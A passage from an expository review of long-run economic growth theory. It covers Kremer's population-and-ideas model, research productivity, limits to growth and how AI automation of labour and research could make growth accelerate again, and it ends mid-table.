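Kremer starts with an economy whose land is fixed:

output = A × P^α

Here A is the level of technology, P is the population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Landowners receive a share 1 − α of output.

Dividing by P gives income per person, A × P^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income is at subsistence, which we can call m, then

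P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general,

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

Kremer then assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore g × P, where g measures inventiveness per person. Substituting this into the last equation gives

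growth rate of P = g/(1 − α) × P.

Population growth is proportional to population, which is the accelerating curve with a scale effect (B) of 1.

This version holds income at subsistence forever, so it can't describe the modern world. In Kremer's fuller version, population can grow by only a few percent a year, so income per person rises once technology improves too fast for population to keep up. He also assumes that people have more children as they escape poverty but fewer once they are richer still, so rising income eventually slows population growth. The model explains why income took off, but it doesn't explain why birth rates fell, which Kremer assumed based on other research.

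### When the loop accelerates

A larger population may not produce proportionally more ideas, since people can waste effort inventing the same thing twice. New ideas may also become harder or easier to find as technology advances. A more general equation, which Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, allows for both:

growth rate of A = θ × P^λ × A^(φ−1)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. If λ = 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If φ = 1, a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it is. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as technology advances.

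Since income stays at subsistence, A equals m × P^(1−α). Putting this into the equation leaves population as the only variable, with an exponent of

B = λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ).

The second term is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. A smaller land share reduces this drag, because each improvement in technology then supports a larger increase in the number of inventors.

| Land share (1 − α) | φ | B, with λ = 1 | Growth rate after population doubles |
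|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 1 | 2 times as high |
| One third | 0 | 0.67 | 1.6 times as high |
| One third | −2.1 | −0.03 | almost unchanged |
| One tenth | −2.1 | 0.69 | 1.6 times as high |

The value of −2.1 comes from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity, which Roodman cites. With a land share of one third, this value makes B almost exactly zero. People and ideas would still increase each other, but growth would stay exponential, so the loop could not explain why growth sped up.

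Kremer himself considers one third a high estimate of land's share. He reasons that landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest, and that even very poor economies did some work that needed little land, such as making clothes. If people can also accumulate capital, land's share may be nearer one tenth, and the loop accelerates strongly even with φ at −2.1. Roodman uses a share of one tenth in a related model, where output rather than labour produces new ideas. He finds that a constant level of output could be stable only if ideas got harder to find at least about three times as steeply as modern American data suggest.

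We don't know whether a figure from modern laboratories applies to farmers in 5000 BCE, but we can infer one from historical data instead. Roodman's estimate of B for population, 0.56, implies a φ of about −0.3 if λ is 1 and land's share is one third. On those assumptions, ideas did get harder to find, but much less steeply than they do now.

Population history alone can't confirm this, because different combinations of λ and φ give the same B. For example, B is also 1 when λ = 0 and φ = 4, but then people play no part in invention and technology speeds up by itself. Kremer rejects this combination because each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high, and no such acceleration happened after the Second World War. He also looked for places that had populations of different sizes and no way for technology to spread between them.

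### Regions cut off after the ice age

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and the same population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster until Columbus restored contact.

The table shows his figures for about 1500. To get the predictions, he chose the value of g/(1 − α) that gives the right density for the Old World, then applied it to the other regions.

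| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Eurasia and Africa) | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. He adds a fifth region, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to population, four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

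Those odds are calculated as if population were the only advantage of a large region, but more land also means more kinds of plants, animals and climate. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more species suitable for farming than Australia, which may be enough to explain why Australians didn't take up farming. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from the effect of species.

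Predicting the densities is a harder test than predicting their ranking, and the model does less well on it. It correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would have similar densities despite their different sizes, but the Americas had more than six times the density it predicts. The model also needs a value of g/(1 − α) more than six times as high as the one that fits world population history. Kremer can narrow both gaps by assuming that 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million. For the Americas, he can also treat sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. That raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

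The densities are uncertain, and Kremer acknowledges that his figures for the Americas and Australia are at the low end of the published range. Some researchers now put Australia's population before colonisation at about 2.5 million. That would raise its density to 0.33, almost equal to the American figure in his table, though higher estimates for the Americas would widen the gap again.

Tasmania's place in the ranking is also open to dispute. Kremer mentions that its people lost the ability to make bone tools, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later argued that isolation had left them with too few skilled people to learn from. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reply in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were simple to make, and Tasmanians went on making harder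 things, such as seaworthy bark canoes and woven baskets. This is good evidence against a general decline, but it doesn't show that Tasmanians invented as much as mainlanders did. If we leave the order of Tasmania and Australia open, the probability of getting the rest of Kremer's four-region ranking by chance is one in 12, up from one in 24 for the full ranking.

### Do larger societies have better tools?

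Anthropologists have tested the link between population and technology on many more societies, usually by counting each society's tools and the parts in each tool. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two of the eight supported an effect of population.

Both supporting studies looked at people who produced food. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd found that islands with fewer people had simpler technology around the time of early European contact. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, a difference that the risk of food shortages did not explain. Vaesen and colleagues object that larger societies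 also have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who may make complex tools because they practise more. This is a fair objection to one theory of how skills survive, but it weakens the idea loop less, because specialists could be one way that larger populations produce more ideas.

However, in a paper-plane experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could copy from two or four earlier designers made no progress from one generation to the next, while people who saw only one earlier design did improve. The researchers suggest that too many examples overloaded people's memories. This shows that access to more ideas doesn't always help, although a small group making paper planes is a poor model of a continent where inventors work on thousands of different problems.

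Many of these studies also count the tools a group owned at a single point in time, whereas Kremer's theory concerns how quickly technology improves. A small group that trades with its neighbours can also draw on their ideas, so its own population may be the wrong number. The evidence makes a link between population and invention plausible for farming societies, but considerably less so for foragers.

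### Education and the fall in births

Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory (2000) keeps a version of the loop for early history but explains why it ended. As population grows, technology improves faster. While technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need from their parents, and extra schooling brings little benefit. When it changes quickly, schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Better-educated people then speed up technology further.

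This explains the fall in births that Kremer had to assume. In the theory, faster growth lowers the birth rate, which then slows growth, while slower growth has the opposite effect. Davidson thinks this kind of balance could help explain steady modern growth. The theory therefore predicts one transition from slow to fast growth, and gives no reason to expect another unless something overrides this feedback. Davidson is wary of relying on it too heavily, because it is complicated and its authors designed it to reproduce the history it explains.

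According to Davidson, most economic models of very long-run growth put even more weight on a single change around the Industrial Revolution. In one by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people at first use methods that need a lot of land, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Technology improves steadily, for reasons outside the model, until producers find it profitable to switch to methods that need little land. Growth then speeds up because land no longer holds it back. An economy can escape its dependence on land only once. Another fixed input could hold growth back in the same way, but the model doesn't predict that anyone will find a way around it.

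### Coal, knowledge and institutions

Historians usually look for causes specific to eighteenth-century Britain or Europe. Robert Allen argues that growth sped up in Britain because high wages and cheap coal made machines cost less than the workers they replaced. Suppose a machine costs $100 a year to run and does the work of one person. An employer who pays workers $150 a year gains by buying it, but one who pays $70 loses. The machine is therefore worth developing only where wages are high enough. Engineers later improved the machines enough to make them profitable in places with lower wages too.

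Allen's account explains well why inventors concentrated on saving labour and why they did so in Britain, but it explains less well why they succeeded. Wages also rose in Europe after the Black Death, but no industrial revolution followed. Expensive labour could encourage automation again, but the theory doesn't explain why this would lastingly raise the growth rate instead of producing a single gain in output.

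The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on what people knew. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2017) describes the earlier world as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". People found methods that worked but rarely knew why, so they improved them mostly by luck and slow adjustment. Water power, for instance, improved slowly over almost two thousand years. In the eighteenth century, engineers began to use careful experiments and mathematics, and progress accelerated sharply. In other work, Mokyr traces this change to a European culture in which scholars shared their findings and hoped to make them useful.

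This explanation doesn't fit textiles well, because the new spinning and weaving machines used principles that an ancient Greek engineer could have understood. Mokyr accepts that science mattered more in some cases than in others and that several famous inventors had little formal training. His argument better explains why invention continued after the first machines than why it began.

Mokyr also describes how political institutions held growth back. Before 1750, rich regions grew mainly through trade and specialisation, and their wealth attracted rulers and armies who took it. The southern Netherlands prospered in the early sixteenth century, until Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes ruined them. A richer economy may therefore grow more slowly because it is more worth plundering, whereas in the idea loop a larger economy grows faster because it has more inventors. Better institutions can remove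 that obstacle, but growth then rises only to the rate technology allows. Mokyr adds that even without plunder, gains from trade run out unless there is new technology.

He calls the Industrial Revolution a "phase transition", meaning that it changed how the economy worked as well as how fast it grew. He sees no technological reason for growth to slow down now. But people can move from trial and error to science only once, so his account supports another jump in growth only if someone finds a way of producing knowledge that improves on science as much as science improved on trial and error.

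The loop is the only one of these explanations that predicts acceleration as a normal result of growth.

### Why China did not industrialise first

If more people meant more ideas, China should have had an advantage over Europe. In Kremer's own figures, China had 160 million people in 1700 and Europe had 120 million. By 1800, China had 330 million and Europe had 180 million.

He replies that ideas spread, so the relevant population is everyone a society is in contact with. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from around the world, although few of the inventors were Belgian. People had carried inventions across Eurasia for thousands of years. The loop therefore predicts that the Old World would industrialise before the Americas or Australia, but not which part of the Old World would do so first.

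Kremer also allows inventiveness per person to vary with institutions and income. A more crowded country may be poorer, but this would make it produce fewer ideas overall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Differences in institutions are a simpler explanation for why a populous country might invent less than a smaller one. In 1700, the average European needed to be only a third more inventive than the average Chinese person for Europe to produce as many ideas as China. Institutions, or better access to useful knowledge, could easily have made that much difference.

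The other accounts suggest what the difference was. In Allen's account, Chinese labour was too cheap for the machines to be profitable. Mokyr notes that China's economy grew considerably under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279), and that its wealth tempted the Mongols and other invaders. He also cites the economist Justin Lin, who argued that large populations had the advantage as long as invention came from experience, because more craftsmen made more lucky discoveries. This would explain why Chinese ceramics and Indian textiles were better than European ones. Once invention began to depend on systematic knowledge, the number of people with that knowledge mattered more than the number of craftsmen.

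Lin's argument supports the loop for most of history. If he is right, though, growth depends on how many people can work at the frontier of knowledge, and total population is a reasonable proxy for that number only while almost anyone can make a discovery by accident.

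## Why has growth been steady since the late nineteenth century, and can that last?

By the late nineteenth century, death rates in the richest countries had already fallen. From about 1880 birth rates fell too, although incomes were rising. These two declines, together called the demographic transition, removed a step from the idea feedback loop. More ideas still led to more output, but more output no longer led to more people to have ideas.

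Davidson calls an input to production "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Factories are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in building more. Population was accumulable while extra food kept more children alive. Since about 1880, extra output in the most advanced economies has made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. He thinks this is why models in which growth accelerates fit the years before 1900 much better than the years since.

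### How losing one input ends an acceleration

A model economy that Roodman built to illustrate long-run growth shows how much one input can matter. Output depends on technology, on capital, schooling and population (each raised to the power 0.3), and on natural resources (raised to the power 0.1). A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% at once. People then invest some of the extra output in more inputs, which raises output again, and so on. If the powers of the inputs that respond in this way add up to c, output eventually rises by

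1 + c + c² + ... = 1/(1 − c) percent.

Meanwhile, research gets harder. Using American data for 1930 to 2015, Roodman finds that for each 1% improvement in technology, society must spend about 4% more on research to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

| Inputs that grow with output | Eventual rise in output from 1% better technology | Extra research spending needed |
|---|---|---|
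| Capital, schooling and population | 10% | 4% |
| Capital and schooling | 2.5% | 4% |
| Capital only | 1.4% | 4% |

Suppose that research receives a fixed share of output. While population responds to output, research funding rises by more than steady growth requires, so growth accelerates. Once population stops responding, funding rises by too little, and growth slows unless something else adds researchers. Roodman chose the powers as round numbers for illustration, and the 4% may not apply to earlier centuries, but the gap between 10% and 2.5% leaves a lot of room for error.

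The dates alone support a simpler version of the argument. In Roodman's table, the successive doublings of world output since 1820 took about 63, 33, 36, 15, 19 and 20 years. Doubling times stopped shrinking in the 1960s, when population growth peaked. If a larger population speeds up progress, the obvious explanation is that economic growth stopped accelerating because population growth did. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

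This is a good first approximation, but falling birth rates can't explain why world growth slowed in the 1970s, because someone born in 1968 could hardly have done research before 1990. The argument works better for the frontier countries, where birth rates fell from about 1880 and growth in income per person stopped accelerating a few decades later.

It also leaves out population growth. The world has two and a half times as many people as it did in 1960, so if each person still improved technology by the same percentage, technology would be advancing two and a half times as fast. Something must have offset the extra people, and the leading explanation is that ideas have become harder to find.

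### Why the number of researchers has to keep growing

Charles Jones proposed the standard model of this in 1995. Economists call it "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. It uses the equation that Kremer borrowed for his theory of population, with β in place of 1 − φ:

growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

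As before, A is the level of technology and λ is the effect of extra people on progress. L is now the number of researchers only, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side must be constant too, so L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. This gives

long-run growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β.

The economy moves towards this rate by itself. When technology grows faster than the formula's rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, the increase in researchers more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth picks up.

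Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β for the United States from 1930 to 2015. They compared the growth rate of technology with the amount of research, which they measured as spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. Research productivity, the percentage improvement from a given amount of research, fell by about 3.1% for every 1% rise in technology. That makes β about 3.1 if λ is 1. Roodman gets 4 because he divides spending by consumer prices instead of wages. According to Horii (2025), in *Non-exponential growth theory*, Bloom and colleagues also found β above 1 in almost all the individual industries they studied.

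With β at 3.1, each time technology doubles, a year of one researcher's work improves it by less than an eighth of the percentage it did before. Technology grows by about 1.3% a year (4/3.1) if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, but by only about 0.3% if the number of researchers grows by 1%.

The estimate of β is open to dispute. Formal research spending covers only part of what people do to innovate, as Callum Jones and colleagues point out, and there is little data on it before the Second World War. They also cite Alexey Guzey and others, who found that Bloom's conclusion depends on how one measures productivity. Over a much longer period, ideas may not have become harder to find so quickly. Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of world output implies a β of about 0.8, compared with 4 for modern America on the same basis.

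The semi-endogenous model explains why growth in income per person did not speed up over about 80 years, even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income.

Roodman is less convinced, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed close to its average. A supporter of the model can reply that American firms use ideas from abroad, and that a growing share of workers do research. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the outlook for growth worse, because the share of workers doing research can't rise forever. If 1% of a constant workforce did research and their number grew by 4% a year, everyone would be a researcher after 117 years. Horii reports that Charles Jones concluded in 2022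 that growth must eventually end, because population, the share of people in research and years of education all have upper limits.

### If the number of researchers stops growing

Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising. The equation then gives a growth rate after t years of

1% / (1 + 0.01 × β × t).

With β at 3.1, growth halves in 32 years and falls to 0.24% after a century. Technology keeps improving, but it takes about 240 years to double and another 2,100 years to double again. Growth soon becomes too slow to notice within a lifetime, as it was for most of history.

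The result depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, so that twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as much progress, the American record implies a β roughly half as large. Growth would then fall to about 0.4% after a century, which is still a steep decline.

A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. With a constant population, technology eventually passes any given level, but if the population keeps shrinking at a constant rate, technology stagnates below a ceiling as the population disappears. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only about 100 years of work at today's level, so technology can never rise above what a constant number of researchers would reach in a century, about 1.6 times its starting level. With a decline of 0.5% a year, the ceiling is about 1.9 times.

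Such a decline doesn't require an extremely low birth rate. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. At 1.6, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before, which is a decline of about 0.9% a year if generations are 30 years apart. The world was still above replacement in the late 2010s. But even in the high version of the United Nations' 2019 projections, which Roodman cites, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If the number of researchers grew by 0.7% a year, technology would grow by about 0.2% a year.

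These calculations assume that research depends on people and that the share of people doing research has stopped rising. That share may keep rising for a long time, because many people who could do research, especially in poorer countries, have never had the education or the job to do it. Training them could keep the number of researchers growing for decades after population peaks. The model's prediction that growth will slow is therefore much firmer than its prediction of when.

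### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

The additive model of Jones and colleagues also predicts slower growth, but it isn't based on population. It assumes that total factor productivity (TFP) tends to rise by a constant amount each year. They compare it with an exponential model, in which TFP tends to rise by a constant percentage. In both models, the trend can drift over time.

They fitted both models to American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946. For each year, they used the data available by then to forecast TFP ten years ahead. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, in units where TFP in 1890 equals 1. They first gave the exponential model a 90% probability, then updated this as each forecast could be checked against the data. Up to 1960 the data hardly favoured either model. By the end of the period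 nearly all the probability had moved to the additive one.

If TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That increase was 2.5% growth in 1947 but only 1% by 2007, when TFP had reached 2.5. On this view, there is no productivity slowdown to explain, because TFP has kept rising by about the same amount each year.

The additive model also did better in 22 of 23 countries between 1950 and 2022. The exception is Ireland according to the paper's text, but Greece according to its table of forecast errors. In South Korea and Taiwan, TFP rose in a nearly straight line even during their "miracle" decades. The evidence for China was ambiguous. American professional forecasters also seem to expect something close to additive growth.

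Output per hour grows faster than TFP because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. If capital's share of output is one third, output per hour rises in proportion to TFP to the power 1.5. If TFP rises by a constant 0.025 each year, growth in output per hour falls from 1.3% a year in 2019 to 0.8% in 2100.

That forecast holds only if the amount added each year doesn't change, and it has changed before. In the authors' estimates, it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, as American industry adopted several new technologies on a large scale. Neither model predicted the change. Philippon, one of the authors, has argued elsewhere that TFP at the frontier followed a straight line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one until 1930, and an even steeper one since. This is closer to Hanson's steps than to Roodman's curve, and it allows for another step up. Even a model that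 describes ninety years very well can fail to predict a break.

The authors suggest that their results imply a φ close to zero, and so a β close to 1. That follows only if the amount of research stayed constant. If research effort rose while TFP grew by the same amount each year, each researcher must have added less to TFP in absolute terms, and β must be above 1. They accept that additive growth doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

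The table below compares the forecasts for technology over a century. All start from growth of 1% a year, and the last two use a β of 3.1.

| Assumption | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage | 2.7 | 1% |
| Constant amount | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| Constant number of researchers | 1.6 | 0.24% |
| Researchers decline by 1% a year | 1.4 | 0.12% |

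### Steady growth has no simple explanation

Growth has been constant for 150 years. Expecting it to stay constant is a sensible default if some mechanism keeps it that way, but economists have had great trouble finding one.

Many growth models produce a constant growth rate by setting β to exactly 0, so that a constant number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage forever. If β is slightly above 0, growth fades, and if it is slightly below, technology reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call this exact requirement a knife-edge condition. Davidson cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of models needs some knife-edge condition, and sees no particular reason to expect the real economy to meet one.

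Growth can look steady for a century, though not forever, if the condition holds only approximately. With β at 0.1 and growth starting at 2%, the rate would still be about 1.5% after 150 years, which would be hard to tell from steady growth in noisy data. But Bloom's β of 3.1 is far from 0.

The semi-endogenous model avoids that knife edge, but it gives constant growth only if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, which nobody expects to continue indefinitely. In Pietro Peretto's alternative model, competition keeps growth steady. Research would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep appearing and spread the research more thinly, at just the rate that holds growth constant. Davidson finds some of the implications implausible. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a government could make output infinite by banning new firms. He still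 thinks the model suggests that some balancing force might exist, and he slightly raises his expectation of steady growth.

Horii questions what a constant growth rate means. Statisticians value two neighbouring years' output at the same prices, calculate the percentage change, and link these changes into a long series, rather than measuring the size of the economy directly.

Suppose everything people bought last year would cost $98 at this year's prices, and they buy the same things again plus $2 worth of new products. Measured growth is 2/98, or about 2%. If older products keep getting cheaper relative to new ones, measured growth can be 2% again next year and every year after. Measured output then grows exponentially, even though the economy adds the same number of new products each year and makes no more of the old ones.

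In Horii's basic model, this can continue with a constant population and a φ of 0, so it needs neither a knife-edge condition nor ever more researchers. But if φ is well below zero, as Bloom's estimates suggest, inventing new products also gets harder, and a constant number of researchers would introduce fewer each year. Horii's theory shows that steady measured growth could, but not necessarily will, last longer than the semi-endogenous model implies.

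Roodman argues that when every input responds to output, standard growth models either accelerate or decay. They produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. He therefore finds past acceleration easier to explain than the steady growth that followed, and suspects that the steady period may be a temporary departure or a transition to something slower. Davidson similarly holds that the lack of a good theory makes steady growth a less secure forecast, but doesn't favour acceleration over decline. The evidence on population and research productivity favours decline, as long as people do the research.

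### How far can growth continue in a finite galaxy?

The argument from limits reaches a weaker conclusion but depends on far fewer assumptions about how growth works. Karnofsky calculates that 8,200 years of 2% growth would require several of today's world economies per atom. His count of atoms is generous, because he divides a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, to get at most 5.4 × 10^69. Nobody could bring in matter from beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. The exact figures hardly matter, since halving the number of atoms would bring the limit forward by only 35 years.

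The usual reply is that value need not depend on matter. Karnofsky grants that a single experience could in principle be worth more than everything on Earth, but he tries to show how strange 10,000 years of growth would be. He imagines the best second of someone's life and assumes, very generously, that it is worth as much as a year of today's world output. A year of such seconds would be worth about 30 million times as much. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living such a year, 2% annual growth would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky puts it at 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

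This argument works well against anyone who thinks that better songs and medicines could keep the trend going indefinitely in something like human life. But Karnofsky assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of everything that makes output valuable, and Horii's theory gives a reason to doubt this. In the example with the $98 basket, the series also reaches about 10^70 times its starting value after some 8,000 years, although the economy has added only 8,000 years' worth of new products and nothing in it need be 10^70 times as good as anything today.

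Horii doesn't think such growth is fake. He asks whether you would go back 200 years in return for an arbitrarily large budget. If no sum would persuade you, because nobody could buy modern medicine then, the gain since that time is infinite when measured in money. An enormous multiple may therefore mean only that people in the past couldn't buy what people in the future can.

So the number of atoms limits the physical quantity of goods, but doesn't strictly limit measured output. For the reply to hold, though, people would have to spend thousands of years inventing products they prefer to the old ones. Karnofsky says he never meant to prove continued growth impossible. He asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to last for another hundred centuries. Horii's model shows how growth might last that long, but gives no evidence that it would.

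Energy sets a much earlier limit on physical growth. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's total output in about 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. Economic output could keep growing after energy use levelled off, but each unit would have to use less and less energy. After a thousand years of 2% economic growth with flat energy use, a dollar's worth of output would use about one 400-millionth as much energy as at the start.

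Roodman makes the physical point in terms of entropy, which measures how far energy has spread out into forms that can do no work. Production uses up concentrated energy, and the Earth receives a limited flow of it from the Sun and its own interior. Standard growth models leave this out because they treat production as if it left its inputs unchanged. Roodman concedes that value exists in consumers' minds and that consumers could in theory come to like disorder, but he considers this possibility academic.

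### When growth uses up its own resources

Roodman also simulated an economy that can damage what it depends on. He began with the model described above and chose starting values that keep output low for thousands of years before it explodes around 1800. When he lowered the initial technology, capital and schooling by about a third of one percent, the economy never took off and instead sank into permanent poverty.

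In that first version, the stock of natural resources is fixed. He then let it grow by 0.1% a year on its own and shrink in proportion to output. For a long time the economy was too small to deplete resources much, so they accumulated and brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output surged, it consumed resources faster than they could recover. The stock plunged, and output soon fell to zero.

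The simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not reach infinite output, even in a mathematical model. But it is weak evidence about the real economy, because Roodman chose the rates of recovery and depletion for illustration, and people in the model keep investing the same share of output however scarce resources become. In reality, rising prices would push people to conserve resources and look for substitutes, which is why he hopes the scenario is unrealistic. Prices only encourage people to conserve things that somebody owns and sells, however, so the scenario is a more serious warning about losing a stable climate than about running out of copper.

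### A deadline thousands of years away

Many readers of *This Can't Go On* wondered why a limit 8,000 years away should matter to them. Karnofsky answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* by looking at history as if he were billions of years old. On that timescale, growth at the present rate began only recently. If it can't last for more than another 82 centuries, this century will probably be among the 80 or so with the fastest growth of all time.

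We can't infer from that conclusion whether growth will next rise or fall, or whether the change will come in 2050 or in the year 5000. Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years.

If Bloom's β is right and people continue to do the research, the number of atoms in the galaxy will probably never limit economic growth. Once the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would take more than two thousand years to double twice, so growth would fall far below 2% long before the economy approached that limit.

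## Could machines that do human work make growth speed up again?

The forecasts of slowing growth assume that people do the research. If companies could buy machines to do it, the number of researchers could keep rising while the population shrank. Davidson argues that this would repair the link that broke around 1880. Extra output once fed more people, and in future it could pay for more AI systems.

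He starts from a deliberately extreme example, in which Google announces robots that can do any job a person can, and for less money. The supply of labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots. Firms can invest part of their output in more robots, so labour can accumulate again.

Davidson thinks less capable AI would probably be enough if it quickly automated a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use.

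No one can test this argument directly with modern data, because no economy has yet been able to replace its workers with machines. A second argument relies only on the ordinary economics of investment, so rejecting the idea loop doesn't refute it.

### What full automation does by itself

Today, adding more capital (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment) brings diminishing returns. Davidson imagines handing out more and more laptops. At first people get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, doubling capital raises output by only 26% if the workforce and technology stay the same.

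Suppose an economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output. People invest 25% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. In the first year, capital grows by 3.3%. As capital builds up, each dollar of it produces less, until investment only replaces what wears out. Output is then 29% higher than at the start and stops growing unless technology or the workforce improves.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so

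output = A × K

growth rate = saving rate × A − depreciation rate.

K is the stock of capital, and A is the yearly output from each dollar of it. If A is 1/3 and the rates of saving and depreciation are the same as before, the economy grows by 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3%, a year. This is no faster than the ordinary economy grows in its first year, but the growth rate no longer falls over time.

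Full automation therefore need not cause explosive growth. If A doubled, growth would rise to about 11.7% a year. Growth of 30% would require an A of 1.4, more than four times the starting value of 1/3. Higher saving alone couldn't raise growth to 30%, because at the starting value of A, even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 28% a year.

Cheaper machine workers would raise A. Suppose they make up two-thirds of the capital, much as wages make up two-thirds of income in the ordinary economy. If their price halves, A rises by 59% and growth reaches 8.2%. If their price falls to a ninth of its original level, growth reaches 31%.

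Improvements in other technology would also raise A. If A improved by 2% a year, growth would pass 30% after about 70 years, and at 1% a year it would take about 140. In this model, growth keeps rising as long as technology improves, but Davidson notes that output never becomes infinite in finite time.

Land and other resources that investment can't increase would slow things down. Davidson gives a formula for this case, based on a 2001 model by Hanson:

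growth rate = c / (1 − c) × yearly improvement in capital's productivity

Here c is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over work. The table assumes that capital starts with 30% of income, labour with 60% and land with 10%, and that capital's productivity improves by 2% a year.

| Share of labour's work that machines do | Capital's share of income | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
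| None | 30% | 0.9% |
| Half | 60% | 3% |
| Nine-tenths | 84% | 10.5% |
| All | 90% | 18% |

Automating the last tenth of the work adds more to growth than automating the first half. The formula also assumes that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If this is harder than the formula assumes, tasks that stay scarce could keep growth well below these figures.

Hanson's full model separates computers from other capital and assumes that computers' productivity doubles every two years. In the model, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45% when computers take over all human labour. The result depends on computers continuing to improve this fast after automation. In the simpler formula, halving the rate of improvement halves growth.

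### When machines also do the research

The model so far does not explain why technology improves. If machines do research, faster growth can make technology improve faster. The research equation from the last two sections still applies, with machines in place of researchers. In that equation, λ is the effect of extra research effort, and β is the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

Suppose that technology improves by 1%, and that land and other fixed inputs earn a share n of output. Firms invest some of the extra output in machines, which produce still more output, and capital eventually rises by 1/n percent. If a constant share of capital does research, this speeds up progress by λ/n percent. Harder ideas slow it down by β percent. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger:

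λ/n > β, or λ − n × β > 0.

The left side of the second version is Kremer's formula for the scale effect in the farming age, with machines in place of people. The two loops are therefore similar, at least in their mathematics.

Bloom's American data give a λ/β of about 0.32, so growth would accelerate if fixed inputs earned less than about 32% of output. If they earned 10%, each 1% improvement in technology would speed up progress by about 10%, while ideas getting harder to find would slow it by about 3%. Davidson uses slightly different values and gets 9% and 3%. Even if ideas got harder to find three times as steeply as Bloom estimates, growth would just about accelerate.

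Machines that did only research would have a much weaker effect. If firms still needed people to make goods, 1% better technology would bring only about 1% more output and 1% more research machines. Growth would accelerate only if λ were greater than β. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this case in 2017 with λ set to 1, so growth would accelerate in their model only if β were below 1.

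| What machines can do | Condition for accelerating growth | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Make goods | No fixed input limits production, and technology keeps improving | Probably not, because of land and natural resources |
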